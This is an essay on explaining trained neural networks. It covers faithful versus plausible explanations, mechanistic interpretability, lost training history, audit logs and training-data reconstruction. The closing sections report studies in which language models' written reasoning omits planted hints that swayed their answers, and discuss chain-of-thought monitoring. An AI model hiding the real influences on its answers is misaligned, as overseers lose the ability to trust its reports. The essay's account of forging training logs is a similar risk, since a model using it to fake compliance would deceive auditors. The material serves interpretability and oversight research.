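# Recovering a trained neural network's reasons: mechanistic and post-hoc explanation

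## What a network's reason is and what makes an explanation faithful

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its programmers choose only the outline, which includes the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, the connections between units and the learning algorithm, as Kästner and Crook (2024) mention in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. An automatic training procedure produces the rules that lead from input to output, in the form of millions or billions of numbers, so anyone who wants to know why a finished network gave a particular answer has to work it out afterwards. Two overlapping lines of research, post-hoc explanation and mechanistic interpretability, try to do this.

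The numbers that training sets are the network's weights. Each unit multiplies the values that reach it by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, while activations change with every input. Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs the network on examples, sums up its errors in a single number L, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes L smaller. For a weight w, one update is

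w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight and η is a small step size. This is gradient descent, and training repeats the update a great many times. In offline training the updates stop before anyone puts the network to use, and the weights then stay fixed. The finished network holds the final value of each weight and no record of why it has that value.

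### Four kinds of reason

Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. Four quite different answers could all be true:

- The input evidence is the part of the application on which the refusal depended. It might be the applicant's debts: with half the debts, the network would have approved the loan.
- The mechanism is the series of internal steps from application to refusal. Early layers might combine debts and income into something like a ratio, which later layers turn into a low score.
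- The training cause is the set of training examples and updates that made the network behave this way. The bank's old records might contain many indebted borrowers who defaulted.
- The justification is the consideration that makes refusal sensible, for instance that a borrower who cannot keep up the payments ends up worse off. The network need not store anything of the kind.

We can know one of these without knowing the others. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text from the internet, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the label identifies the input evidence but, as Kästner and Crook point out, does not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. A study of CLIP's internals helped explain this by finding units that respond to both images and text. Knowing about these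 units made the behaviour easy to predict.

Knowing a mechanism, in turn, reveals little about how it arose. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic research has generally described what networks learned and left much room for work on how and why the mechanisms form. Sometimes researchers find the training cause while most of the mechanism stays unknown. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a case from Anthropic, whose researchers used a tool that translates activations into English sentences. The sentences suggested that early checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as a Russian one. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had paired translated prompts with untranslated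 responses. The data explain where the fault came from, but not how the weights produced a response in the wrong language from an English prompt.

Unlike the other kinds of reason, a justification may exist only outside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine an AI system that recommends a stock. The user wants to hear about the company's business, not just that the system has a good track record. If the business is sound, that would justify the purchase even if the recommendation came from an unrelated pattern in the data. Similarly, the bank may have an excellent policy reason for refusing indebted applicants while its network refuses them because of their postcodes.

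### Post-hoc and mechanistic explanation

A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that was not designed to provide one. A well-known example is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's classification to find which input features weighed most. Another is the counterfactual explanation, which gives a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, like the halved debts above. Kästner and Crook grant that such methods are useful to the people affected by a decision, but object that neither shows how the network's internal structure maps inputs to outputs, or how the network will behave in new situations.

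*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a trained network's inner computations into algorithms people can understand. Most of this work begins after training, as post-hoc explanation does, although the name suggests that the two are opposites. Researchers disagree about how to classify it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) counts several of its standard tools as post-hoc, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a third category, separate from both post-hoc methods and models that are interpretable by design. The label matters less than whether an explanation has to match only the network's outputs or also the steps inside it.

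### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model's reasons. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge acts on it with confidence.

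People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it. Measuring whether explanations improve users' decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. The paper describes an imaginary system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to the model. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the highlights that look sensible and distrust the ones that don't, so their decisions improve even though the highlights are random and reveal nothing about what the model used.

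Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect perfect faithfulness either, and call it a "unicorn". An explanation simpler than the computation leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the explanation does not match the computation. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

"Accurately reflects" is still vague. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) makes it more precise with a distinction from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its internal steps match the model's own. If an explanation is detailed enough to predict the activations at each layer i, its explanatory faithfulness over a particular range of inputs is the degree to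 which the predicted activations sᵢ are close to the model's real activations xᵢ at every layer.

Suppose an analyst at the bank proposes a rule: refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. The rule reproduces all of the network's last 10,000 decisions, so it is behaviourally faithful on those applicants. But the network might be using postcode and age, which happened to correlate with debt in that group. An applicant with heavy debts and an expensive address would expose the mismatch, but only if someone tested such a case. Replacement models, which are more readable networks that researchers train to imitate an original, have the same weakness. Šekrst and Geld note that if faithfulness is judged only by outputs, two mechanisms whose outputs always match in testing count as equally faithful, even when the readable parts of the imitation correspond to nothing in the original.

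Explanatory faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful. A printout of every multiplication the network performed on one application is perfectly faithful, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that it amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, but nobody would learn anything from it. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a minimum level of faithfulness and prefer the least complex explanation that reaches it. They also doubt that layers are the right units for comparing steps, since engineers can often spread the same computation over more or fewer layers.

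Behaviour is still relevant to the study of mechanisms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn against separating the two too sharply. A network's errors on unusual inputs can reveal which of several algorithms it is running, and an internal part explains something only if it affects the network's output.

### Agreement and validity

Researchers usually show such a difference by intervening on an input, an activation or a weight and observing the effect on the output. Madsen and colleagues trained a language model around this idea and set two tests for explanations of this kind.

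The agreement test asks whether the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. Let Δ be the observed change in the network's score for some output, and let Δ̂ be the change that follows from the explanation alone. Agreement requires

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance fixed in advance. If an explanation credits the applicant's debts with lowering the approval score by 2.0 points, it predicts that removing the debts will raise the score by 2.0. Suppose the bank runs the network again and the score rises by 1.9. With a tolerance of 0.2, the explanation passes.

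An intervention passes the validity test if training prepared the network for states like the one it creates. "Removing the debts" could mean leaving the field blank. If every application in the training data had a number there, the network's response to a blank shows how it extrapolates to an unfamiliar input, so the 1.9 doesn't measure the role of debt. Entering zero would be safer if enough past applicants had no debts. For changes to activations, Madsen and colleagues ask that the edited values stay within ranges the network actually produces.

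Another Anthropic experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss is a good example of agreement. Researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", they found an active feature, meaning a pattern of activations that stands for one concept, which they took to represent Texas. When they suppressed it and put a California feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento", so the explanation passed a test it could have failed. One reservation is that the features came from a replacement model, although the researchers measured the effect in the original. The answer is also mild evidence that the intervention was valid, because a network pushed into a wholly unfamiliar state would be unlikely to name California's capital.

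An intervention can change a network's output as predicted and still leave it unclear what the altered part does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance, which an intervention can establish, from its causal role, which usually takes more evidence. Šekrst and Geld's paper describes an example in which researchers edited an English description of a model's internal state from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" and made the corresponding change to the activations. The model's choices changed, but this doesn't establish that the researchers had altered a belief, because a stored instruction or a mere leaning towards certain outputs would have responded in the same way. Also, when researchers disable one component, later components sometimes take over part of its work, so the measured effect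 reflects both what the component did and how the rest of the network reacted. Hu and colleagues recommend interventions for which rival accounts of a component predict different results.

### Whether there is anything to recover

All these tests assume that a network has reasons that people could state. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does. A trained network performs well on inputs that were not in its training data, which it can do only by exploiting regularities in the data. Data with regularities can be described more briefly than by listing every case, and the network's learned structure is in effect such a description. On this view, trained networks contain implicit explanations, and the researcher's job is to extract them.

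Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw support from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were nowhere near true. They apply it first to networks, whose success suggests that their internal representations correspond to real things in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations. If an explanation keeps predicting the activations layer by layer, and the representations it refers to hold up under intervention, it would be a strange coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong. They conclude that each network's implicit explanation is well defined and unique.

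The opposing view is that researchers impose a story on the computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) offers vivid evidence for it. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis of the day. Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations, to tell positive reviews from negative. The probe did well enough to pass for a discovery, although this BERT had learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues would give up the search for the one true algorithm and treat explanations as models, judged by how useful they are for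 prediction and control.

The salmon result is a strong reason not to trust a method just because its output looks sensible, but it counts less against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main claim. A network with random weights still passes along information about which words a sentence contained, so a probe can find sentiment there without any learned structure. This doesn't show whether a trained network has learned structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument is weakest on whether there is a unique explanation. A network's success is good evidence that something inside it tracks the world, but several descriptions of that something might predict the network's activations equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the field's own criteria rule this out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that some networks memorise answers or rely on bags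 of faulty heuristics. They conjecture that people could understand whatever is inside a network, but they don't yet argue for it.

Williams and colleagues take a position in between. They think networks have real causal structure but no single correct division into parts, just as biologists can study the same animal as organs, cells or molecules. The best division depends on what the researcher wants to do. Other sceptics focus more on what is achievable than on what exists. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* suggests that the goal may be too ambitious, after years of well-funded projects whose findings did not last.

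Both camps test explanations in much the same way, by checking whether they correctly predict the effects of interventions. They disagree about what to do when two incompatible explanations pass every test equally well. Someone who shares Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view must hold that at least one explanation is wrong and keep looking for an experiment that shows this, whereas a pragmatist can keep whichever is more useful.

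## What training keeps and what it discards

A program can lack the reasons for what it does even when people wrote every line of it. For example, researchers at MIT built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor in the 1970s to help doctors prescribe digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. A helpful dose of digitalis is not much smaller than a poisonous one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to it. One step in the program therefore checked the calcium in the patient's blood. If the level was above 10, or if the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, the program cut the dose by a factor of 0.75.

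Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) describes how the program could translate this code into English, so a doctor could read about the threshold and the factor. The medical reason was missing because nobody had put it in the code. High calcium and digitalis both raise the heart's automaticity, the tendency of parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker to set the pace. Together they can cause a dangerous disturbance called ventricular fibrillation. The programmers used this knowledge when they wrote the step, but the program could run without it. Swartout calls such reasoning "compiled out".

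Users noticed the gap in 1979, when Swartout asked medical students and fellows to try the program and say aloud any questions they had. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer the question himself, explaining that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

### Recording the reasons

Swartout's solution was a second program, XPLAIN, which wrote large parts of the digitalis adviser and recorded how it did so. XPLAIN starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller and smaller goals until it reaches basic operations such as multiplying two numbers. It works from medical facts, such as the effect of calcium on automaticity, and from general principles of treatment. One principle is that if a condition makes a drug's harmful effects worse, the adviser should check for it and reduce the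 dose when it is present. XPLAIN compares this principle with the facts, finds that calcium fits, writes the calcium step, and saves the match. If a doctor types "why?" when the finished adviser asks for the calcium level, XPLAIN looks up the saved match and prints the chain of causes in English.

Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake that nobody could have seen from the old adviser's number for myxedema, a thyroid disease. The adviser treated the disease as another cause of sensitivity to digitalis and applied a factor of 0.67. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, explains that this step would not fit the principle, which requires the effects of the condition and the drug to be at least additive. According to the medical literature, myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so the drug builds up in the body, but the heart does not become more sensitive to it.

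Some of the reasons still went unrecorded. XPLAIN prompted its developer to type in numerical constants, so it could explain why high calcium lowers the dose but not why the new factor was 0.8 when the old one had been 0.75.

Swartout also considered working backwards from finished code to the reasons behind it, which would have made it possible to explain any program. But an analyser would need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN. It would also have to infer the principles from the code, and more than one set of principles might fit. People who study trained networks face much the same problem, but without the meaningful variable names that the digitalis code had.

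### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend drugs, stored its knowledge as if/then rules. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by its builders, traces its explanations to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was working on. Randy Davis then turned this into a WHY command, which a doctor could repeat to move up from the current question to the program's overall goal. He also added a HOW command for exploring other branches of the reasoning.

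*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether a patient's defences against infection are weakened. The doctor types WHY three times and learns that the answer helps to establish whether the patient is immunosuppressed. That helps to establish whether the patient is taking steroids, which bears on the cause of the patient's meningitis. The last rule in the chain applies when the meningitis is bacterial and the evidence is only circumstantial. Under this rule, taking steroids counts as evidence for *E. coli*, with a weight of 0.4, and for two other bacteria, with weights of 0.2 and 0.1.

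These traces are faithful because they list the rules the program used, but they give only the mechanism, not the justification. The steroid rule omits the reason steroids are connected with those bacteria, which is that steroids weaken the immune system and allow bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection.

Clancey discovered how much MYCIN's rules left out when he tried to teach medical students from them. One rule forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight but leaves out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The omission matters because, as Clancey points out, experts who know what a rule is for can break it in an unusual case.

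Some questions about MYCIN had no good answer. The program tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, and the numbering was arbitrary. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, that could simply be because rule 535 came before rule 543.

The experts did not always have the reasons either. When Clancey and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey concluded that most of the rules did not summarize reasoning that someone had gone through step by step. So a reason can be absent from a program because the programmers left it out, as with digitalis, or because nobody had spelled it out.

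### Two histories with the same weights

Gradient descent is an extreme case of the latter, since nobody formulates the rules a network learns. Training does have a history, but a very small model is enough to show that the finished weights may not preserve it.

Suppose a bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan from two facts. Let x₁ be 1 if the applicant has a regular salary and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the applicant has savings. The prediction is

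ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and the target y is 1 for a borrower who repaid. The loss is half the squared error, L = ½(ŷ − y)², so its rate of change with each weight is (ŷ − y)xᵢ. With a step size of 0.5, the update for each weight is

wᵢ ← wᵢ + 0.5 (y − ŷ) xᵢ

Both weights start at zero.

In history A, the bank trains the model on two borrowers who both repaid. The first had a salary but no savings, so the input is (1, 0). The model predicts 0, the error is 1, and the weights become (0.5, 0). The second had savings but no salary, so the input is (0, 1). The model predicts 0 again, because the weight on savings is still zero, and the weights become (0.5, 0.5).

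In history B, the bank trains the model once, on a single borrower who had both a salary and savings and repaid. The input is (1, 1), the model predicts 0, and both weights rise by 0.5, again ending at (0.5, 0.5).

This model's mechanism is easy to read. It adds half a point for a salary and half a point for savings, and does nothing else. But no experiment on the finished model could reveal which of the two histories produced it, because both produce exactly the same model.

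The difference would matter to an applicant who asks why savings count in their favour. In history A, they count because someone with savings and no salary repaid. In history B, they count because the only borrower had both, and the update divided the credit equally. Bank B has no evidence that savings help without a salary, although its model treats savings the same way as bank A's. The two banks would also get different models if each left out an example and trained again. Bank A's model would have weights of zero on savings and 0.5 on salary without its second borrower, while bank B's would have zero on both without its only borrower.

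### Keeping a log

The missing history is easy to restore if the bank keeps a log. Each update adds a multiple of the example's input to the weights. For example t, that multiple is the coefficient cₜ = 0.5(yₜ − ŷₜ), so the final weights are

w = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

where x₁ and x₂ now stand for the whole inputs of the first and second examples. In history A the log reads 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1). In history B it reads 0.5 × (1, 1). The sums are equal, but the entries are not.

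We can also use the log to divide a prediction among the training examples. The prediction for a new input x is the sum of cₜ(xₜ · x), where the dot product xₜ · x measures how much x overlaps with example t. For an applicant with savings only, both models predict 0.5. In history A, all of this comes from the second borrower, while in history B it comes from the borrower who had both.

A list of the examples without their coefficients would not be enough, because each coefficient depends on what the model had already learned. Suppose the bank trains on (1, 1) and then on (1, 0), both with target 1. The coefficients are 0.5 and 0.25, and the final weights are (0.75, 0.5). In the opposite order, (1, 0) gets 0.5 and (1, 1) gets 0.25, and the final weights are (0.75, 0.25).

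*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) applies the same idea to each layer of a deep network. A layer's final weights equal its initial weights plus one term for each training example it processed. Each term combines the input that reached the layer with the error signal that training sent back to it. Mathematicians have known this for the simplest networks since the 1960s, but few people had tried to use it on deep ones, mainly because it requires so much storage.

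In the experiments, one network learned to recognise handwritten digits from 3,000 updates, each on a batch of 128 images, so every layer has 384,000 recorded entries. The recorded inputs come to roughly 920 million numbers, for a network with about 1.3 million weights.

The log helped explain a failure. Irie and colleagues trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. It mistook one clear "1" for a "3". The log showed that, in the last layer, the image overlapped most with training pictures of dresses, which shared the label 3. The digit examples were all still in the log, and leaving out the clothing entries would have restored the earlier performance. The finished weights contained only the total of these entries, in which the digit and clothing examples interfered.

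Even a full log gives only a rough account of a deep network's answers. For each test image, Irie and colleagues added up its overlap with the training images of each class, then checked whether the class with the highest total matched the network's answer. In the last layer, the two matched for about 85% of the images the network classified correctly but only 60% of those it got wrong. These totals leave out the error signals, which the log also contains.

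### Whether a log can be trusted

A log is useful as evidence only if it is hard to fake. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) raises this problem for privacy law, which can require a company to remove a person's data from a trained model. The paper shows that the company cannot use the final weights to prove it has done so, because training can reach the same weights from two datasets with no examples in common.

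A detailed log does not prove that the person's data was left out of training either. The logs that Thudi and colleagues discuss contain checkpoints, the examples behind each update and settings such as the step size, so an auditor can recompute every step. But an update depends only on the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest company could replace every logged batch that included the person's data with one that omits it but gives nearly the same update. The auditor's calculations would still match the log within the small tolerance needed to allow for differences between computers.

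Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, argue that such forgery is harder than it sounds. They prove that, for linear regression and simple networks, the set of substitute examples shrinks at least proportionally as the auditor allows less error. The chance of finding one among natural data is tiny, so a forger would probably have to construct strange-looking examples, which an auditor could search for. They also cite earlier work in which rounding errors grew during training until exact replication became infeasible.

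These results conflict less than they seem to. Dixit and colleagues consider a forger who has to match the original training step by step, whereas histories A and B have different numbers of steps and only need to end with the same weights. A log with frequent checkpoints is therefore fairly strong evidence of how training went, but the final weights alone are weak evidence.

### Traces of the examples in finished weights

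Finished weights sometimes reveal training data. In 2022 Haim and colleagues reconstructed training images from a classifier's weights alone. Their method relies on a mathematical result that, in certain networks trained for long enough, the direction of the weights approaches a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example that the network only just classifies correctly. An attacker who knows the weights can search for images that would satisfy this relationship. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), the method has recovered dozens of training images almost perfectly, but only from simple networks with at most a few thousand training examples.

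But the equation has many solutions. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves this for networks with one hidden layer. If two training examples have the same label and switch on the same hidden units, some point on the line between them can replace both, and the equation still holds. An attacker can also split one example into two. This is the ambiguity of histories A and B in a more realistic network. If the training data don't vary in every direction, there are infinitely many alternative training sets, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one. In the paper's experiments, reconstructions were worse when the attacker knew less beforehand about what the data looked like.

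How much survives in the weights also depends on the update rule. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) trained small networks on 500 images using stochastic gradient descent, Adam or Muon, then tried to recover the images. Muon's networks gave the clearest reconstructions in the main experiments, gradient descent gave coarser ones, and most of those from Adam were unrecognisable. Habani and colleagues suggest that Adam's reconstructions were poor because the corresponding equation for Adam uses only the positions and signs of the largest weights, and so contains much less information about the examples.

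Habani and colleagues obtained clear reconstructions with an attack that used no prior knowledge of what images usually look like. This is consistent with the proof that such knowledge is necessary, because they judged success by comparing each reconstruction with the real training images. An attacker who has only the weights can't make that comparison, and so can't be sure which recovered images are genuine.

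Large language models also keep traces of their training, including the order of the examples. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that they memorise recent examples more strongly, and that later examples weaken the effects of earlier ones. A developer can use this to test whether someone else's model is derived from theirs, by checking whether that model assigns higher probabilities to text that came late in the original training run. The test needs the developer's record of the training order, and can't reconstruct that order if the record is lost.

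### A complete mechanism without labels

Deep networks have a second problem, unrelated to lost history. The weights and architecture fix every step of the computation, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* emphasises that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient. The difficulty it identifies is the system's complexity, not secrecy. But the weights have no labels. The digitalis code had a variable called the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia (high calcium), whereas in a network a number such as 0.75 appears among millions of others with no name to show what it represents.

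It isn't even possible to attach meaning to a weight's position or size. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units, which feed into the output:

ŷ = v₁ · ReLU(a₁x) + v₂ · ReLU(a₂x)

ReLU is a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let the first unit have a₁ = 2 and v₁ = 3, and the second a₂ = −1 and v₂ = 4. For x = 1 the output is 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6, and for x = −1 it is 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4.

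If we swap two hidden units in the same layer, together with their weights, every output stays the same because the order of a sum makes no difference. A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders, all of which compute the same function. So unit 7 in one network need not correspond to unit 7 in another, even if the two networks do the same thing.

We can also change the sizes of the weights without changing the network's behaviour. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If we raise a₁ from 2 to 20 and lower v₁ from 3 to 0.3, the first unit's activation for x = 1 rises from 2 to 20, but its contribution to the output is still 6. Someone who ranked units by their activations or incoming weights would wrongly conclude that this one had become ten times as important.

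Neither change does much harm to an explanation. An analyst who understands one version of the network can understand them all, because the changes, like renaming the variables in a program, don't alter what the network does. They do show that an explanation has to describe how units affect the output, not where the units are or how large their values are. A harder problem is that a unit may not stand for any single concept, partly because networks can store more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition.

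Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. We couldn't tell history A from history B even with a perfect description of the bank's model, and a complete log of a deep network's training wouldn't show what its hidden units compute. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which training examples a layer combines but not how the combination becomes a meaningful output.

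### Whether offline training is to blame

An online learner, which continues to update while it is in use, loses its history just as a network trained beforehand does. Suppose the bank starts using its model after the first borrower in history A and updates it when the second one repays. The calculation and the final weights are the same as before, so the online model has lost exactly as much of its history.

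Online learning can make past decisions harder to explain because it keeps changing the model's weights. If a bank's model refuses an application in March and the applicant asks why in June, the weights that produced the refusal may no longer exist unless the bank saved a checkpoint. If the model was trained offline, the bank can still run the same application again and examine every step.

Several older methods also learn offline but keep much more of their training data. The nearest-neighbour method stores all its training examples and gives a new case the same answer as the most similar stored one. With this method, the two banks' histories would remain distinct. For an applicant with a salary and no savings, bank A could cite its first borrower as the precedent, and bank B could cite the borrower who had both a salary and savings.

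Support vector machines keep some of their examples. They separate two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them, and only the examples at the edge of the gap, or on the wrong side of it, determine where the boundary goes. These examples are the support vectors. The score for a new input x is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where xᵢ is a support vector, yᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), αᵢ is its coefficient, K measures the similarity of two inputs, and b is a constant. This has the same form as the bank's log. When K is a complicated measure of similarity, the machine usually has to store the support vectors to make predictions at all, so anyone can look up the cases behind a decision.

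When K is the dot product, however, a programmer can add up the terms in advance and save a single list of weights. The saved model makes the same predictions but no longer contains the training cases. Training is the same either way, so the cases are lost only because of what the programmer chose to save.

Decision trees keep rules instead of cases. A tree might send applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income down one branch and record that 70 of the 80 past borrowers on that branch defaulted. The rule has meaningful labels, and the count summarizes the training cases behind it. But no one can identify the 80 borrowers unless the bank kept its records, and many different sets of borrowers could have produced the same tree. Very large trees are hard to follow, even with meaningful labels.

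The timing of training makes little difference to how well a learner's answers can be explained. If a learner stores its examples, people can trace an answer to the cases behind it, and if it stores labelled rules, they can read its mechanism. Deep networks trained by gradient descent normally store neither, and a record of their training survives only if someone kept a log.

Such a log would still contain less than XPLAIN's record did. XPLAIN used medical facts and principles to write each step, so its record included the reasons for each step. Gradient descent uses only examples, errors and a step size. A complete log of the bank's training could identify the borrowers who made the model favour savings, but it would contain no argument for favouring savings. Logging also has to start before training, since Irie and colleagues note that their analysis does not work on models that are already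 trained.

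## Asking the model for its own account

Language models can answer "why?" in ordinary English. Asking takes almost no effort and requires no access to the weights. Suppose the bank replaces its network with a language model that reads loan applications as text. The model rejects an application, a clerk asks why, and the model answers that the applicant's debts were too high for their income.

A model's account of how it reached an answer may be true, but ordinary training gives little reason to expect that. Language models learn mostly by predicting human writing, and later from ratings of their responses. Both reward explanations that resemble what a sensible person would write, without checking them against the activations that produced the answer. Madsen and colleagues argue that the reasoning models write before answering can likewise be plausible without any connection to the computation.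 Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, describes the schoolbook method of carrying digits when asked how it added two numbers, although its circuit works differently.

### Before the answer and after it

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce each token, it runs all the text so far through its layers once. Researchers call this a forward pass.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, because the model takes it as input, whereas an explanation written afterwards can't have done so. If the model writes "debts of 18,000 on an income of 40,000 come to 45%", that sentence becomes part of the model's state, and later passes can use the 45% without working it out again.

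A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that any longer series of steps has to go through the text the model writes at some point, so the text serves as working memory. But this guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text, and the rest may stay in the activations, where readers can't see it.

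### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Changing a model's written reasoning can show whether its answer depends on that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left. Having the full reasoning instead of none changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On those science questions, the model would usually have given the same answer without the reasoning.

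The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When they changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. In this case, the model's answer clearly depended on the written numbers.

In one further test, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the model was not simply benefiting from extra forward passes. In another, rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against a secret code in the phrasing. But larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks.

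Newer models write far more reasoning, much of it after the answer has settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) repeated the cutting test on three recent models, using only cases in which reasoning had clearly helped. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. The jump came after 13–23% of the reasoning for Google's gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Later sentences often expressed doubt or announced another check, but the answer hardly ever changed.

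Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the jump and removed everything after it, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole text and altered 20% of the numbers after the jump, it kept its answer in 95%. They conclude that the later steps have little or no influence. That is slightly too strong, because although the model doesn't need the later steps, altering half of the numbers in them still changed 28% of the answers.

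### Planted hints

An answer can depend both on the written reasoning and on something it omits. Researchers test for omissions by planting a known influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with cues such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues changed models' answers but did not appear in their explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to write at length before answering. Hints that had changed the model's answer appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it.

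Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. One hint attributed the option to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. A language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual reasoning models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 35.5% for the hint about an earlier conversation and 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key.

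These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its score in the earlier study, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a looser standard and possible updates to the model. Scoring the same cases by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The second method counted any mention of the professor's opinion, while the judge, which gave the lower rates, looked for signs that the answer relied on it. So the models nearly always mentioned the opinion, but in almost half the cases they did not present it as a reason for the answer.

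In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, though final answers may just be brief. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the mentions.

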